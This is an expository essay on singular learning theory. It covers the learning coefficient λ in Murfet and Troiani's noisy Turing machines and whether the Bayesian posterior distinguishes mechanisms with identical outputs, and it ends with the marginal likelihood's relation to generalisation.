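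Error correction does affect λ. Suppose we allow only d kinds of misreading, and the program still gives the right output whenever at most C of them occur during a run. A wrong output then takes at least C + 1 errors. If each misreading has a probability of about r, the probability of a wrong output is at most proportional to r^(C+1), so H is at most proportional to r^(2(C+1)). Keeping H below a tolerance ε only requires r to be below a multiple of ε^(1/(2(C+1))). In d dimensions the volume of such codes is at least proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))), which gives Murfet and Troiani's bound:

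λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

A program that corrects nothing has C = 0, and the bound is the usual d/2. Correcting any single error halves it.

Whether redundancy lowers λ depends on whether the program reuses its code or duplicates it. Take a program with 20 kinds of misreading, each harmful on its own, so that λ = 10. If it runs the same rows three times and takes a majority vote, it corrects any single error in those rows, and the bound falls to 20/4 = 5. If it instead keeps three separate copies of the rows and runs each copy once, there are 60 kinds of misreading, and the bound is 60/4 = 15, which is higher than the unprotected program's λ of 10.

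Both calculations assume that the voting never fails. John von Neumann studied this kind of majority voting in the 1950s, and later researchers designed Turing machines that keep working when faults affect the correction machinery. Murfet and Troiani do not address such faults. They also point out that no program can correct every possible misreading in their setting, because an error in the last lookup of the state goes straight to the output. The bound therefore covers only a chosen set of misreadings, with every other table entry held fixed. Extra rows for error correction can also be misread, so the bound cannot show that adding them would lower λ on the full space.

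### The machine detectA

The paper's fully worked example is a machine called detectA, which accepts strings of A's and B's that contain at least one A. It starts in the state "reject". When it reads a B it moves right, and when it reads an A it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. Murfet and Troiani run it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, each with equal probability.

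The machine has three symbols and two states, so there are 30 kinds of misreading. For 24 of them, one error never changes the output on any of the six strings. The other six can do damage on their own:

| Row of the table | Misreading | Inputs it can spoil (number of ways) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blank, in reject | switches to accept | B (1) |
| A, in reject | stays in reject | BA (1) |
| A, in accept | goes back to reject | A, AB, AA (1 each) |
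| B, in reject | switches to accept | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| B, in reject | head stays put | BA (2) |
| B, in reject | head moves left | BA (1) |

One of these entries tells the machine to switch from "reject" to "accept" when it reads an A. On the input BA, the machine reaches the A in its second and last step, so if it misreads the entry then, it ends in "reject", which is the wrong answer. On inputs that begin with A, the switch happens in the first step, and a single misreading does not change the answer, because in the next step the universal machine checks every row for a match, using a fresh value of the state for each check. If one of those values is wrong, it either still finds a row that leads to "accept" or finds no matching row and leaves the state at "accept".

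The 24 remaining kinds are harmless individually but not in combination. On the input A, for instance, the machine might write a B over the A in its first step, then misread the row for a B in state "accept" and return to "reject". So C = 1 on these 24 coordinates, and the bound is 24/4 = 6 instead of 12.

The Hessian curves in four of the 30 directions. The harmless misreadings account for 24 of the 26 flat directions. The other two are flat because three of the remaining six misreadings spoil only BA, which makes their influence functions proportional. Murfet and Troiani call the result remarkable. I find it less surprising, because each input can contribute at most one curved direction, so six inputs can give at most six. The three inputs that begin with A are vulnerable to exactly the same misreading, so they contribute one direction between them, which lowers the maximum to four. The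 count therefore depends heavily on the list of test strings as well as on the program.

Murfet and Troiani note that the two extra flat directions also lie outside the space of noisy codes. Moving along them would make one misreading more likely while giving another a negative probability. Inside the space, all six harmful misreadings have to be rare.

We can therefore bound λ for all 30 coordinates together, which Murfet and Troiani do not do. For H to stay below ε, each of the six harmful misreadings must have a probability below a multiple of √ε. That restricts the volume to at most a multiple of ε³, so λ is at least 3, with each harmful misreading adding 1/2 to the bound. The 24 others matter only in combination, so their probabilities can be as large as a multiple of ε^(1/4), which contributes a factor of ε⁶ to the volume. The total volume is then at least proportional to ε⁹, so λ is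 at most 9. A regular model with 30 parameters would have λ = 15, so detectA is penalised much less than its parameter count suggests. But its exact coefficient could be anywhere from 3 to 9, and that range may be too wide to rank it against another machine.

### Do any two machines have different coefficients?

Murfet and Troiani compare detectA with a second machine that gives the same answers. Clift and colleagues found this machine in 2021 by sampling from the posterior rather than writing it by hand. It is stranger than detectA because it replaces each A or B it reads with a blank and, after finding an A, moves left instead of staying put.

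The comparison covers one misreading, in which the machine reads an A in state "reject" and fails to switch to "accept". In both machines, this error makes the output wrong only for the input BA, and in only one way. If w is the probability of this misreading, then for both machines H is w²/6 to second order and λ is 1/2 along this line. Murfet and Troiani explain that the differences between the two programs do not matter for errors in this entry. So the paper's only direct comparison of two programs shows no difference, even though its abstract says the posterior can discriminate between algorithms with the same predictions.

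The earlier paper does not fill the gap. Clift and colleagues proved an upper bound on λ that depends on program length. If a machine uses M′ of the M available states and N′ of the N available symbols, λ is at most ½(M + N) × M′ × N′, because entries in rows that the machine never uses can take any value. They also estimated λ by sampling. For detectA, their estimates, which they describe as rough, ranged from about 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the length of the strings and the sampling temperature. For a task that checks whether a string has as many A's as B's, the estimates were around 4, compared with 120 for a regular model of the same size. The more important limitation is that each estimate is for a task rather than a particular machine, because the sampling ranged over all the programs that solve the task. Tom Waring's master's thesis, *Geometric perspectives on program synthesis and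 semantics* (listed under October 2021 on Murfet's website, The Rising Sea), extends the setting to a more general class of tasks.

Neither paper gives an example of two machines with provably different coefficients on the full space of noisy codes, but such a pair is not hard to construct. Suppose there are three symbols and six states: "start", "done" and four waiting states. The only training input is the string A, and the correct final state after five steps is "done". The direct machine goes from "start" to "done" and stays there. The detour machine passes through the four waiting states, reaches "done" on the fifth step and stays there. Neither machine changes the tape or moves its head. Both ignore the symbol they are reading, so they give the same answer on every input after five or more steps.

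The direct machine uses two rows of its table on this input, each with nine free numbers. The other rows can vary without affecting the output, so λ is at most 18/2 = 9. Clift and colleagues' formula gives the same bound.

The detour machine uses five rows before it reaches "done", and each has five possible wrong next states. Any one of these 25 misreadings can make the result wrong on its own. The universal machine may fail to find the row it needs and leave the state unchanged, so the detour machine falls a step behind and ends in a waiting state. By the same argument as for detectA, λ is at least 25/2 = 12.5. The posterior odds in favour of the direct machine therefore grow at least as fast as n^3.5, although the two programs always give the same output.

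The posterior can prefer one program to another with the same outputs, for Turing machines as well as for the gate model. But the argument relies on the detour machine using a longer table of instructions, so a simple preference for short programs would rank the pair the same way. Murfet and Troiani's more interesting suggestion is that λ is also lower for programs with qualities that length does not capture, such as the ability to recover from errors. Their bound makes this plausible. Proving it on the full space would require two programs of equal length, an upper bound on λ for the one that corrects errors, and a lower bound for the other that exceeds it. I see no reason why such a pair should not exist, but nobody seems to have worked one out.

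### The choice of universal machine

The coefficients also depend on how the universal machine reads the code. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge this, and say it is probably unreasonable to expect any one geometry to be intrinsic to a Turing machine. A table of instructions is only a list of symbols, so the effect of an error in it depends on how the universal machine carries out the instructions.

Their example is a universal machine that detects a certain part of a program, skips it and takes the answer from a built-in look-up table. The structure of the skipped part then does not affect the geometry, because the universal machine never runs it. Similarly, if the universal machine detected the detour in the detour machine and jumped straight to "done", misreadings in the waiting states could become harmless, and the lower bound of 12.5 would no longer hold.

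Murfet and Troiani encode one particular universal machine in linear logic, and they acknowledge that other natural encodings might give a different geometry. There are also many other ways to turn a discrete set of programs into a continuous space. They expect many of these to favor programs with unused symbols, so the link with program length should be fairly robust. But they expect no deeper relation between geometry and program structure in general, since a small change in the parameters need not correspond to any meaningful disturbance of the running program. Their own noise model is unusual in this respect because each check of the current state uses its own simulated history, so two checks at the same moment can give different states.

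Program length, by contrast, shifts by at most a fixed number of bits when the universal machine changes. *From SLT to AIT* reports that even a bounded, computable version of induction over programs remains "somewhat invariant" to this choice. Murfet and Troiani know of no such result for λ and are unsure what form one could take. If a new encoding changed λ by 3, the effect of that change on the odds would grow with every observation.

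Clift and colleagues suggest that a designer could stop the search for programs from getting stuck on wrong programs with a low coefficient λ by adding subroutines to the universal machine. This amounts to offering a higher-level programming language, and it changes which solutions have low λ.

For a neural network, the encoding is less arbitrary because the architecture fixes what the parameters are and how they affect the computation. A claim that the posterior prefers one mechanism in a given network can therefore be definite, but the preference may not hold in a different architecture.

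### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani call the general philosophy they draw from their results structural Bayesianism. It holds that, under the ordinary principles of Bayesian model selection, the posterior often depends on the internal structure of the algorithms that compute a model's probabilities, so it can prefer some structures to others. In their words, the posterior concentrates on programs that "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*". They present this view as a reason to treat interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, as a mathematical science.

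For the paper's noisy Turing machines, it is a theorem that internal structure affects the geometry of the loss, since every Taylor coefficient of H comes from counting errors in the running program. The paper presents the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. It is a reasonable one, because slightly changing a weight also slightly changes the computation.

The other claim, that the posterior depends on this structure, is true in some cases, as the gate and the detour show. But λ is a single number that leaves out most of the geometry, so two programs with quite different structures could easily have the same coefficient. The mathematics also doesn't fully support the word "properly". Programmers would often prefer the program with the lower coefficient, such as the direct machine over the detour, but they also value code that others can read and that works on new inputs, and the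 definition of λ refers to neither.

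## What does the preference change if the predictions are the same?

Murfet and Troiani present their result as contrary to "a purely functional view of inference", on which only the function matters. A defender of that view can reasonably reply that a preference between mechanisms may not matter if it never affects a prediction. A Bayesian predicts by averaging over all settings of the parameters, and this average does not depend on how the posterior divides its probability between two mechanisms with the same outputs.

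### The averaging identity

Given data D, the Bayesian probability of output y on input x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose that every setting in two regions A and B gives y the same probability, q(y | x). If P(A) and P(B) are the posterior probabilities of the regions, their joint contribution to the integral is

P(A) × q(y | x) + P(B) × q(y | x) = [P(A) + P(B)] × q(y | x)

Only the total matters, so moving probability from A to B changes no prediction on any input.

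In the gate model from the previous section, f = a(b·x₁ + c·x₂) and the true function is zero. The shut gate (a = 0) and the zero weights (b = c = 0) both predict a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, so any mixture of the two does too, whether the odds between them are even or 310 to 1.

No test of the outputs could reveal which mechanism a system uses. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two such systems, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain without feedback, whose outputs have the same probability distribution after a fixed delay. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four. The posterior can't replace such a recording, because it gives only the probability of each mechanism given the outputs, and a particular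 trained network may use the less probable one.

### Nearby parameters compute different functions

The identity is correct, but it assumes that every setting in A and B gives the same probabilities, which is not true in the cases where λ matters. If it were true, the likelihood would be equal throughout both regions, and Bayes' rule would leave their odds where the prior had put them, however much data arrived. Yet the odds in favour of the shut gate grow with the square root of the number of observations, n, because each region also contains settings that are close to the exact solutions but do not output zero. With a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = 0, for example, the output is 0.1x₁. The data gradually rule out such settings, and they rule out a larger share of them around the zero weights than around the shut gate.

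These neighbours also affect predictions. The free energy is a negative log probability, so its average increase when one observation is added is the expected loss on that observation. The penalty λ log n grows by λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is about λ/n. Watanabe (2010) states in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that the averaged prediction has an expected excess loss of λ/n, plus terms that shrink faster. This holds under much the same conditions as the free energy formula, and the new observation must come from the same distribution as the old ones.

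If we confine the posterior to the neighbourhood of one solution, the same argument gives an error that depends on that solution's λ. The error is 0.5/n for the shut gate and 1/n for the zero weights, or 0.005 and 0.01 at 100 observations. With ten inputs instead of two, the error for the zero weights rises to 0.05.

The preference changes predictions, but by less as it gets stronger. At 100 observations, the odds for the shut gate are only about 3 to 1, and the two errors differ by 0.005. At 10,000 observations, the odds are 31 to 1, and the errors differ by 0.00005.

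Watanabe illustrated the theory with a network of three hidden neurons and 18 parameters, trained on data from a network with one hidden neuron. Across 100 data sets of 200 observations each, the average excess loss was 0.0264, well below the 0.045 expected from a regular model with 18 parameters, which would have λ = 9. Watanabe's estimate of λ was 5.6, which predicts an excess loss of 0.028. This close agreement is not an independent check, because the estimate seems to come from the same runs.

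### Does a low λ explain why networks generalise?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse denied that results of this kind explain why neural networks do well on new data. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of handwritten digits to classify new ones correctly, although it could also represent many functions that fit the same images and fail on others. Skalse argued that classical theory already explains why any well-behaved learner succeeds with unlimited data. The puzzle is why networks succeed with little data, and that depends on which functions they favour.

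Skalse mainly argued that a function with a low λ need not be simple. The example was a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. Each of the five coefficients is a product of one to five parameters. Given the single data point (1, 1), the constant function 1 seems a better guess than x⁴. But Skalse held that x⁴ has the lower λ, because the parameters can move in more directions without changing it.

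Skalse corrected two errors that commenters found in the set-up, but the claim about λ seems to need another correction. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, λ is 5/2 for both functions, because each coefficient contributes 1/2 however many parameters are multiplied to form it. The functions differ in the multiplicity m. At the most degenerate settings, m is 11 for a function whose one nonzero coefficient is a single parameter, and 7 for one whose nonzero coefficient is the product of five. At a million observations, this difference favours the first function by a factor of about 36,000. A designer can therefore make the razor favour x⁴ over the constant by using a single parameter for the coefficient of x⁴ and the product of five for the constant, which is what Skalse wanted to show.

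Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, and is not meant to measure the intrinsic complexity of a function. Murfet then separated the question of how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Murfet thought that singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, but conceded that it gives no deep reason for the second. Skalse answered that the lack of such a reason was exactly the criticism.

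Skalse also claimed that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map", which takes each setting of the parameters to the function it computes. In a reply posted as *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré said that λ is calculated from the data distribution, the prior and this map together. He is right about the map, and Skalse's own polynomial shows how much it matters. Skalse was closer to the truth about the prior, because λ hardly depends on it.

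The objection about limited data also still partly holds. Murfet called it an empirical question and reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well on fairly small datasets, but left open whether it would for large language models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says the formula's errors with finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

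A single network drawn at random from the posterior also has a higher expected error than the averaged prediction. Murfet gives its expected excess loss as (λ + ν)/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood varies across the posterior. In Watanabe's experiment ν was about 7.9, larger than λ. One random draw would therefore have an expected error of about 0.068, against 0.028 for the average, so λ accounts for less than half of the random draw's error.

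By the end of the thread, both sides agreed that the polynomial is an unusual case and that low λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks, though nobody there proved it. The lack of proof matters most when two mechanisms agree on the training inputs but differ elsewhere, because λ then helps determine the answer on new kinds of input, and no theorem guarantees that the simpler mechanism has the lower λ.

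### Mechanisms that agree only on the training inputs

The averaging identity fails on any input where the mechanisms give different outputs, as the summing loop and the look-up table do at n = 101. If the posterior odds are 10 to 1 for the loop, the averaged prediction assigns about 91% probability to the loop's answer, 5,151, and 9% to the table's answer, 0.

In some cases of this kind, the posterior favours neither mechanism. If x₂ is always zero in the gate model's training data, the excess loss is ½a²b², so the model fits perfectly when either a = 0 or b = 0, whatever the value of c. Swapping a and b leaves the loss unchanged, so with a flat prior the cube around a = 0, b = 1 and the cube around a = 1, b = 0 have equal posterior probability at every sample size. When x₂ is nonzero, however, the shut gate (a = 0) still outputs zero, while the open gate (a = 1) outputs a·c·x₂, which could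 be almost anything because the training data don't constrain c. When the training data did vary x₂, the posterior favoured the shut gate, but the two mechanisms then agreed on every input.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately built networks that differ in this way. They added a small box to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, and made its position depend on the class. They trained some networks with the box and others without it. When they placed the box at random, performance fell substantially in the networks that had learned from it and did not change in the others.

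Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' outputs unchanged. By this definition, the shut gate and the zero weights are similar because they give the same output for every input. The definition concerns how functions extend beyond the training data, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "mechanism". Lubana and colleagues also trained their two groups of networks on different images, so their experiment does not show that a single data set can produce either mechanism.

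Later studies come closer to showing this. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on tasks that several rules solve perfectly, such as checking parentheses. They used each network's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes transformers that learned to count modulo 2, 3 or 5 without writing out the steps. Across random seeds, success on the training distribution did not guarantee success outside it. Deeper networks did better outside it when counting modulo 2, but the problem remained for modulo 3 and 5.

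The size of such differences also depends on the data. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) trained networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on new images. Those trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but their predictions on new images became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The new images came from the same source as the training images, so these networks agreed only on the training sample, not on all inputs from that source.

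A similar test score is even weaker evidence that two networks compute the same function. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks on handwritten digits. Each pair started from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then received the same further training. In 16 of the pairs, the two networks reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both at least 97%, but their internal representations differed measurably and they disagreed on about 3.1% of predictions.

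Mutlu extended the shared training to 50,000 updates for five pairs of networks. The internal difference did not shrink, and the paired networks still disagreed on 2.9% of predictions, although the two groups averaged 98.5% and 98.3% accuracy. Two networks that are each wrong on about 1.6% of images can disagree on at most about 3.2%, which suggests that the paired networks made mostly different mistakes. The study is small and uses an easy task, but it is a good reason not to assume that networks with equal accuracy compute the same function.

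### Further training can separate identical functions

Even two mechanisms that agree on all inputs can come apart when training resumes. Suppose the target for the gate model changes from zero to x₁, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. The excess loss is

½[(ab − 1)² + (ac)²]

and its gradients are

- for a: a(b² + c²) − b
- for b: a(ab − 1)
- for c: a²c

Suppose the gate starts shut, with a = 0 and b = c = 1. Only a has a nonzero gradient, which is −1, so a gradient step of size 0.1 raises a to 0.1. The output becomes 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. The network has begun to learn x₁, but it has also added x₂, which is not part of the target.

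The second network starts from zero weights with a = 1 and b = c = 0. Only b has a nonzero gradient, and the same step makes the output 0.1x₁. Both networks output zero for every input before the step but compute different functions after it. The excess loss falls from 0.5 to 0.41 in the first network and to 0.405 in the second.

If training continues in small steps, both networks reach x₁, because c shrinks for as long as the gate is open. The difference can become permanent if only part of the network is trainable, as is common in fine-tuning. When only the gate can change, the network that starts with its gate shut ends at ½(x₁ + x₂), with half its original loss, and the one that starts with its gate open never learns. When only b and c can change, the network with the open gate reaches x₁ exactly, and the one with the shut gate never learns.

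The shut gate has the lower λ here but takes the worse first step, so the posterior does not always favour the solution that adapts better. λ also doesn't determine the first step, since a shut gate with b = 1 and c = 0 has the same λ as one with b = c = 1 but adds only x₁ in its first step.

Trained networks with lower free energy have tended to adapt better to new data. Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, trained an image network on 64 classes under many settings, then fine-tuned it on 20 new classes while keeping most of it nearly frozen. The training loss often ended at a similar value whatever the settings, so it could not predict which networks would adapt well. An estimate of the free energy around each solution had a correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning of −0.82 on the full new data, and −0.89 in tests with only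 five classes and five examples of each. The two other measures they tried reached −0.77 and −0.63 on the full data, but only −0.44 and −0.19 in the small tests.

This is the most direct evidence that the penalty is informative in practice when losses are similar, but it is only a correlation. Munn and Wei lowered the free energy by using larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which could improve fine-tuning in other ways. They note that their theoretical bound is uninformative when the new data contain labels absent from the original training, and this seems to apply to the 20 new classes in their own experiment. The networks also had similar losses rather than identical outputs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mechanism from that of function.

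Fine-tuning can also leave an unwanted mechanism in place. Lubana and colleagues showed that a network that relies on a misleading cue may keep relying on it after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. They explain this by looking at the loss along the straight line between two solutions in parameter space. If the loss rises along that line, however the neurons are reordered, the solutions must use different mechanisms in the researchers' sense. The loss usually doesn't rise in this way between a network's parameters before and after fine-tuning. This doesn't prove that the mechanism is unchanged, but it removes one reason to think it has changed.

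Mutlu's pairs show a smaller effect of this kind. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new final layer on its internal representation. With 50 labelled examples per digit, one training order gave an average advantage of 0.58 percentage points. With 500, the gap was a negligible 0.09 points.

### Noise, pruning and rounding

Small errors in the parameters can also separate mechanisms with the same outputs. If we add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every parameter of the gate model, while the target is still zero, the average excess loss is as follows:

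| Solution | λ | Loss from noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 | 1/2 | 0.0051 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | 1 | 0.0101 |
| a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 | 1/2 | 0.0101 |
| a = 0, b = 3, c = 0 | 1/2 | 0.0451 |

The first two rows fit the idea that a lower λ means less damage, but the last two do not. The damage from noise of a fixed size depends on how steep the loss is, which affects the constant terms of the free energy but not λ.

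In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), Braun, Grant and Saxe analyzed this kind of damage in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂, so its function depends only on the product of the two matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers.

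Noise in the inputs provably adds a loss that depends only on the product W₂W₁, so the added loss is the same for two mechanisms that compute the same function. Noise in the parameters adds a loss that grows separately with the size of W₂ and the size of the hidden representations. The solutions most robust to parameter noise have representations whose similarities reflect the structure of the task. Good performance on a second data set does not guarantee such representations.

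In a network with one weight in each layer, the weights 1 and 1 compute the same function as the weights 10 and 0.1, and both solutions have λ = 1/2. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each weight, the expected loss is about 0.01 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Under a flat prior, the valley of low-loss weights is about seven times narrower around the second pair, so the posterior gives it about seven times less probability per unit of length along the valley. The posterior therefore favours the first pair, which is more robust to noise, but the factor stays the same with more data.

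Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits. They altered the networks without changing their outputs, by rescaling neurons, duplicating them, or adding neurons with no outgoing connections. When they added noise to the parameters, test error rose faster in the altered networks than in the original. The increase was smaller with duplicated neurons because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

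The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition give an example closer to pruning. Both place the numbers on a circle. The clock adds the two angles, while the pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. When the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint falls at the centre, where every slice meets, so it doesn't determine the answer. Networks compensate by using several circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that when the experimenters cut each network's representation of its inputs to six dimensions, enough for three circles, the clock network still got every answer right, but the pizza network's accuracy was 91.4%. With only one circle, the pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%.

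*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) casts doubt on whether these are two algorithms. It analyses both kinds of network, including a pizza network from the earlier work, as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Even if that is the right level of description for some purposes, the two networks responded differently to the same cut. They also had different architectures, since only the pizza network used constant attention. No single posterior covered both networks, so the result doesn't show which one the razor would favour.

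There is less evidence on rounding. Rounding weights to a grid with steps of 0.35 acts roughly like noise with standard deviation 0.1, so in the gate model it should do about as much damage as the table shows. Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia checkpoints with lower estimated coefficients tolerated coarser rounding, but those checkpoints also made different predictions. A cleaner test would be to round two networks that share an architecture and agree on every output, then compare the damage with their coefficients.

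## Is the marginal likelihood a reliable guide to generalisation?

The model with the higher marginal likelihood often predicts new data better, and researchers since MacKay have chosen between neural networks on that basis. One reason to expect this is that, in large samples, λ determines both the penalty in the free energy and the error of the averaged prediction on new data. But choosing this way can fail badly, because the marginal likelihood also depends on how well a model predicted when it had seen almost no data.

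### One prediction at a time

The probability of a whole data set is the product of the probabilities of its observations, each given the ones before it:

p(D) = p(D₁) × p(D₂ | D₁) × p(D₃ | D₁, D₂) × … × p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the model's prediction for one observation, averaged over a posterior based only on the earlier ones. The marginal likelihood therefore measures how well the model predicts each training point before being updated on it, not how well it fits that point afterwards.

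Reordering the observations changes the factors of the marginal likelihood but not their product. Fong and Holmes (2019) showed in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that, when forecasts are scored by their logarithms, the marginal likelihood is equivalent to a form of cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. This form averages over every size of test set, including the entire data set, so forecasts made before any fitting count as much as those made after the model has been fitted to almost all the data.

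Suppose the data come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Two models have priors for the mean centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 100. After 100 observations that average 1, the first model's prediction for the next observation is centred on 0.99 and the second's on 1.00, with almost the same spread. Yet the first model's marginal likelihood is 61 times higher. If the first observation was exactly 1, it accounts for a factor of 55, because the wide prior spread the second model's first forecast over hundreds of units. The other 99 observations contribute a factor of only 1.1. Increasing the wider prior's standard deviation to 1,000 would raise the ratio from 61 to about 607 but barely change the prediction for the next observation.

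The penalty λ log n also builds up mostly at the start, because the i-th forecast adds only about λ/i to it. With a million observations, about half of it comes from the first thousand.

### When the marginal likelihood picks the worse model

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that the marginal likelihood is well suited to testing fixed hypotheses but not to predicting which trained model will do best. In one example, which uses the same Gaussian problem, they gave a model a narrow prior in the wrong place, with mean 2 and variance 0.07. It had a higher marginal likelihood than a model with a vague prior, even though the second model fitted much better. With ten observations averaging 1, the marginal likelihood under this narrow prior would be about 13 times as high as under the prior with standard deviation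 100, but the next prediction would be centred on 1.59, compared with 1.00 under the wider prior.

In one example, they generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves at nine frequencies, then compared a model with nine frequencies to one with three. The larger model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. Starting from even odds, that difference favours the worse model by about 65 billion to one. The larger model made better predictions once it had seen about 50 points, but its poor early predictions kept its log marginal likelihood below the smaller model's until 297 points.

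The problem was the prior, which gave every frequency the same variance even though the true coefficients shrank quickly at higher frequencies. When Lotfi and colleagues corrected the prior, the nine-frequency model's predictions hardly changed, but its marginal likelihood rose to about that of the small model.

As a partial remedy, they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 factors and keeps the rest:

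p(D_m, …, Dₙ | D₁, …, D_(m−1))

This is the marginal likelihood of the later data, with the posterior from the earlier data as the prior. In the wave example, they conditioned on 85 points and scored the other 15, and the nine-frequency model won. The paper prints the log scores as 28.9 and 11.45, but the first looks like a misprint, because 15 points cannot score more than about 21 if the model uses the true noise level. The result is still plausible, because the larger model was making better forecasts by then.

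Lotfi and colleagues also tested 25 image-recognition networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As they widened the prior, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the test accuracies hardly changed. Tuning the prior's width separately for each layer made the correlation positive again, but tuning a single width for the whole network left it negative among the plain convolutional networks. The conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy for both wide and narrow priors.

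This is weaker evidence against the marginal likelihood itself than the wave example, where the calculation was exact. For the networks, Lotfi and colleagues had to use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to one peak of the posterior. This approximation heavily penalises extra parameters and misses the other peaks. They illustrate the second problem with a model that predicts sin(w), where w is equally likely to be anywhere between −α and α. The same predictions recur every 2π, so widening the interval adds peaks about as fast as it lowers the prior density at each one, and the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant. But the Laplace estimate counts only one peak, so it halves whenever α doubles.

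Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replied that the conditional version can also pick the worse model. One model may have a well-placed prior but be unable to represent the truth, while another can represent the truth but starts with a poor prior. The first forecasts better early on, and the second does better later. Dropping early forecasts from the score helps only if enough of them are dropped. In the wave example, a score based on points 20 to 60 would probably still favour the three-frequency model, even though the larger model is better by the end. Kirsch adds that avoiding this problem can take a lot of data.

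In the image experiments, ordinary validation loss, computed from the averaged prediction, tracked test accuracy about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood did. Holding out some data therefore seems just as good for forecasting test performance. But the conditional marginal likelihood can also be used to tune thousands of settings by gradient descent. Lotfi and colleagues tuned models that combine neural networks with Gaussian processes (which put a prior directly on functions) this way. On small data sets, this worked better than tuning with the ordinary marginal likelihood, though the difference shrank as the data sets grew.

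Both versions can overfit if used to tune the prior too freely. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood of 50 points. Outside the range of those points, the predictions were confident and wrong. A prior fitted to the data will predict them well, so a high score is then no evidence that the model is simple.

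Researchers still use the marginal likelihood for more limited tuning. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes maximising an approximation of it as a common way to set the prior's width, and notes that the exact value cannot be computed for deep networks.

### The link to PAC-Bayes bounds

A high marginal likelihood does provide some guarantee about new data, through what are known as PAC-Bayes bounds. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". These theorems limit the expected error of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution such as the posterior, and they hold with high probability over the choice of training data. In the simplest case, every classifier in the posterior labels all n training examples correctly, and the bound is roughly

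test error ≤ −log p(D) / n

where p(D) is the probability that a random draw from the prior labels every training example correctly. If this is one in a million and n = 100, the expected error is at most about 14%. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites guarantees of this kind in defence of the marginal likelihood and calls the debate "far from concluded". But as Lotfi and colleagues had pointed out, a low marginal likelihood only makes the bound loose, so the model may still predict well. The guarantee also assumes that one chose the model before seeing the data. Picking the best of k models adds log k to the numerator, which for 1,000 models would raise the limit from 14% to about 21%. Tuning a continuous setting of the prior removes the guarantee altogether.

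*Position* (2025) argues that many measures of generalisation are fragile, but it is more favourable to a bound based on the probabilities of functions. This bound rises when some training labels are wrong, correctly ranks three standard image data sets by difficulty, and tracks how error falls as the training set grows. It is robust because, by definition, it does not depend on how the network was trained. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish two networks with the same architecture and training data, even if they use different mechanisms.

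### A razor for functions

A prior over weights implies a prior over functions. The probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[w computes f] p(w) dw

where the bracket equals 1 if the network with weights w computes f, and 0 otherwise. This is the total volume, weighted by the prior, of all the settings that compute f, whatever mechanism they use.

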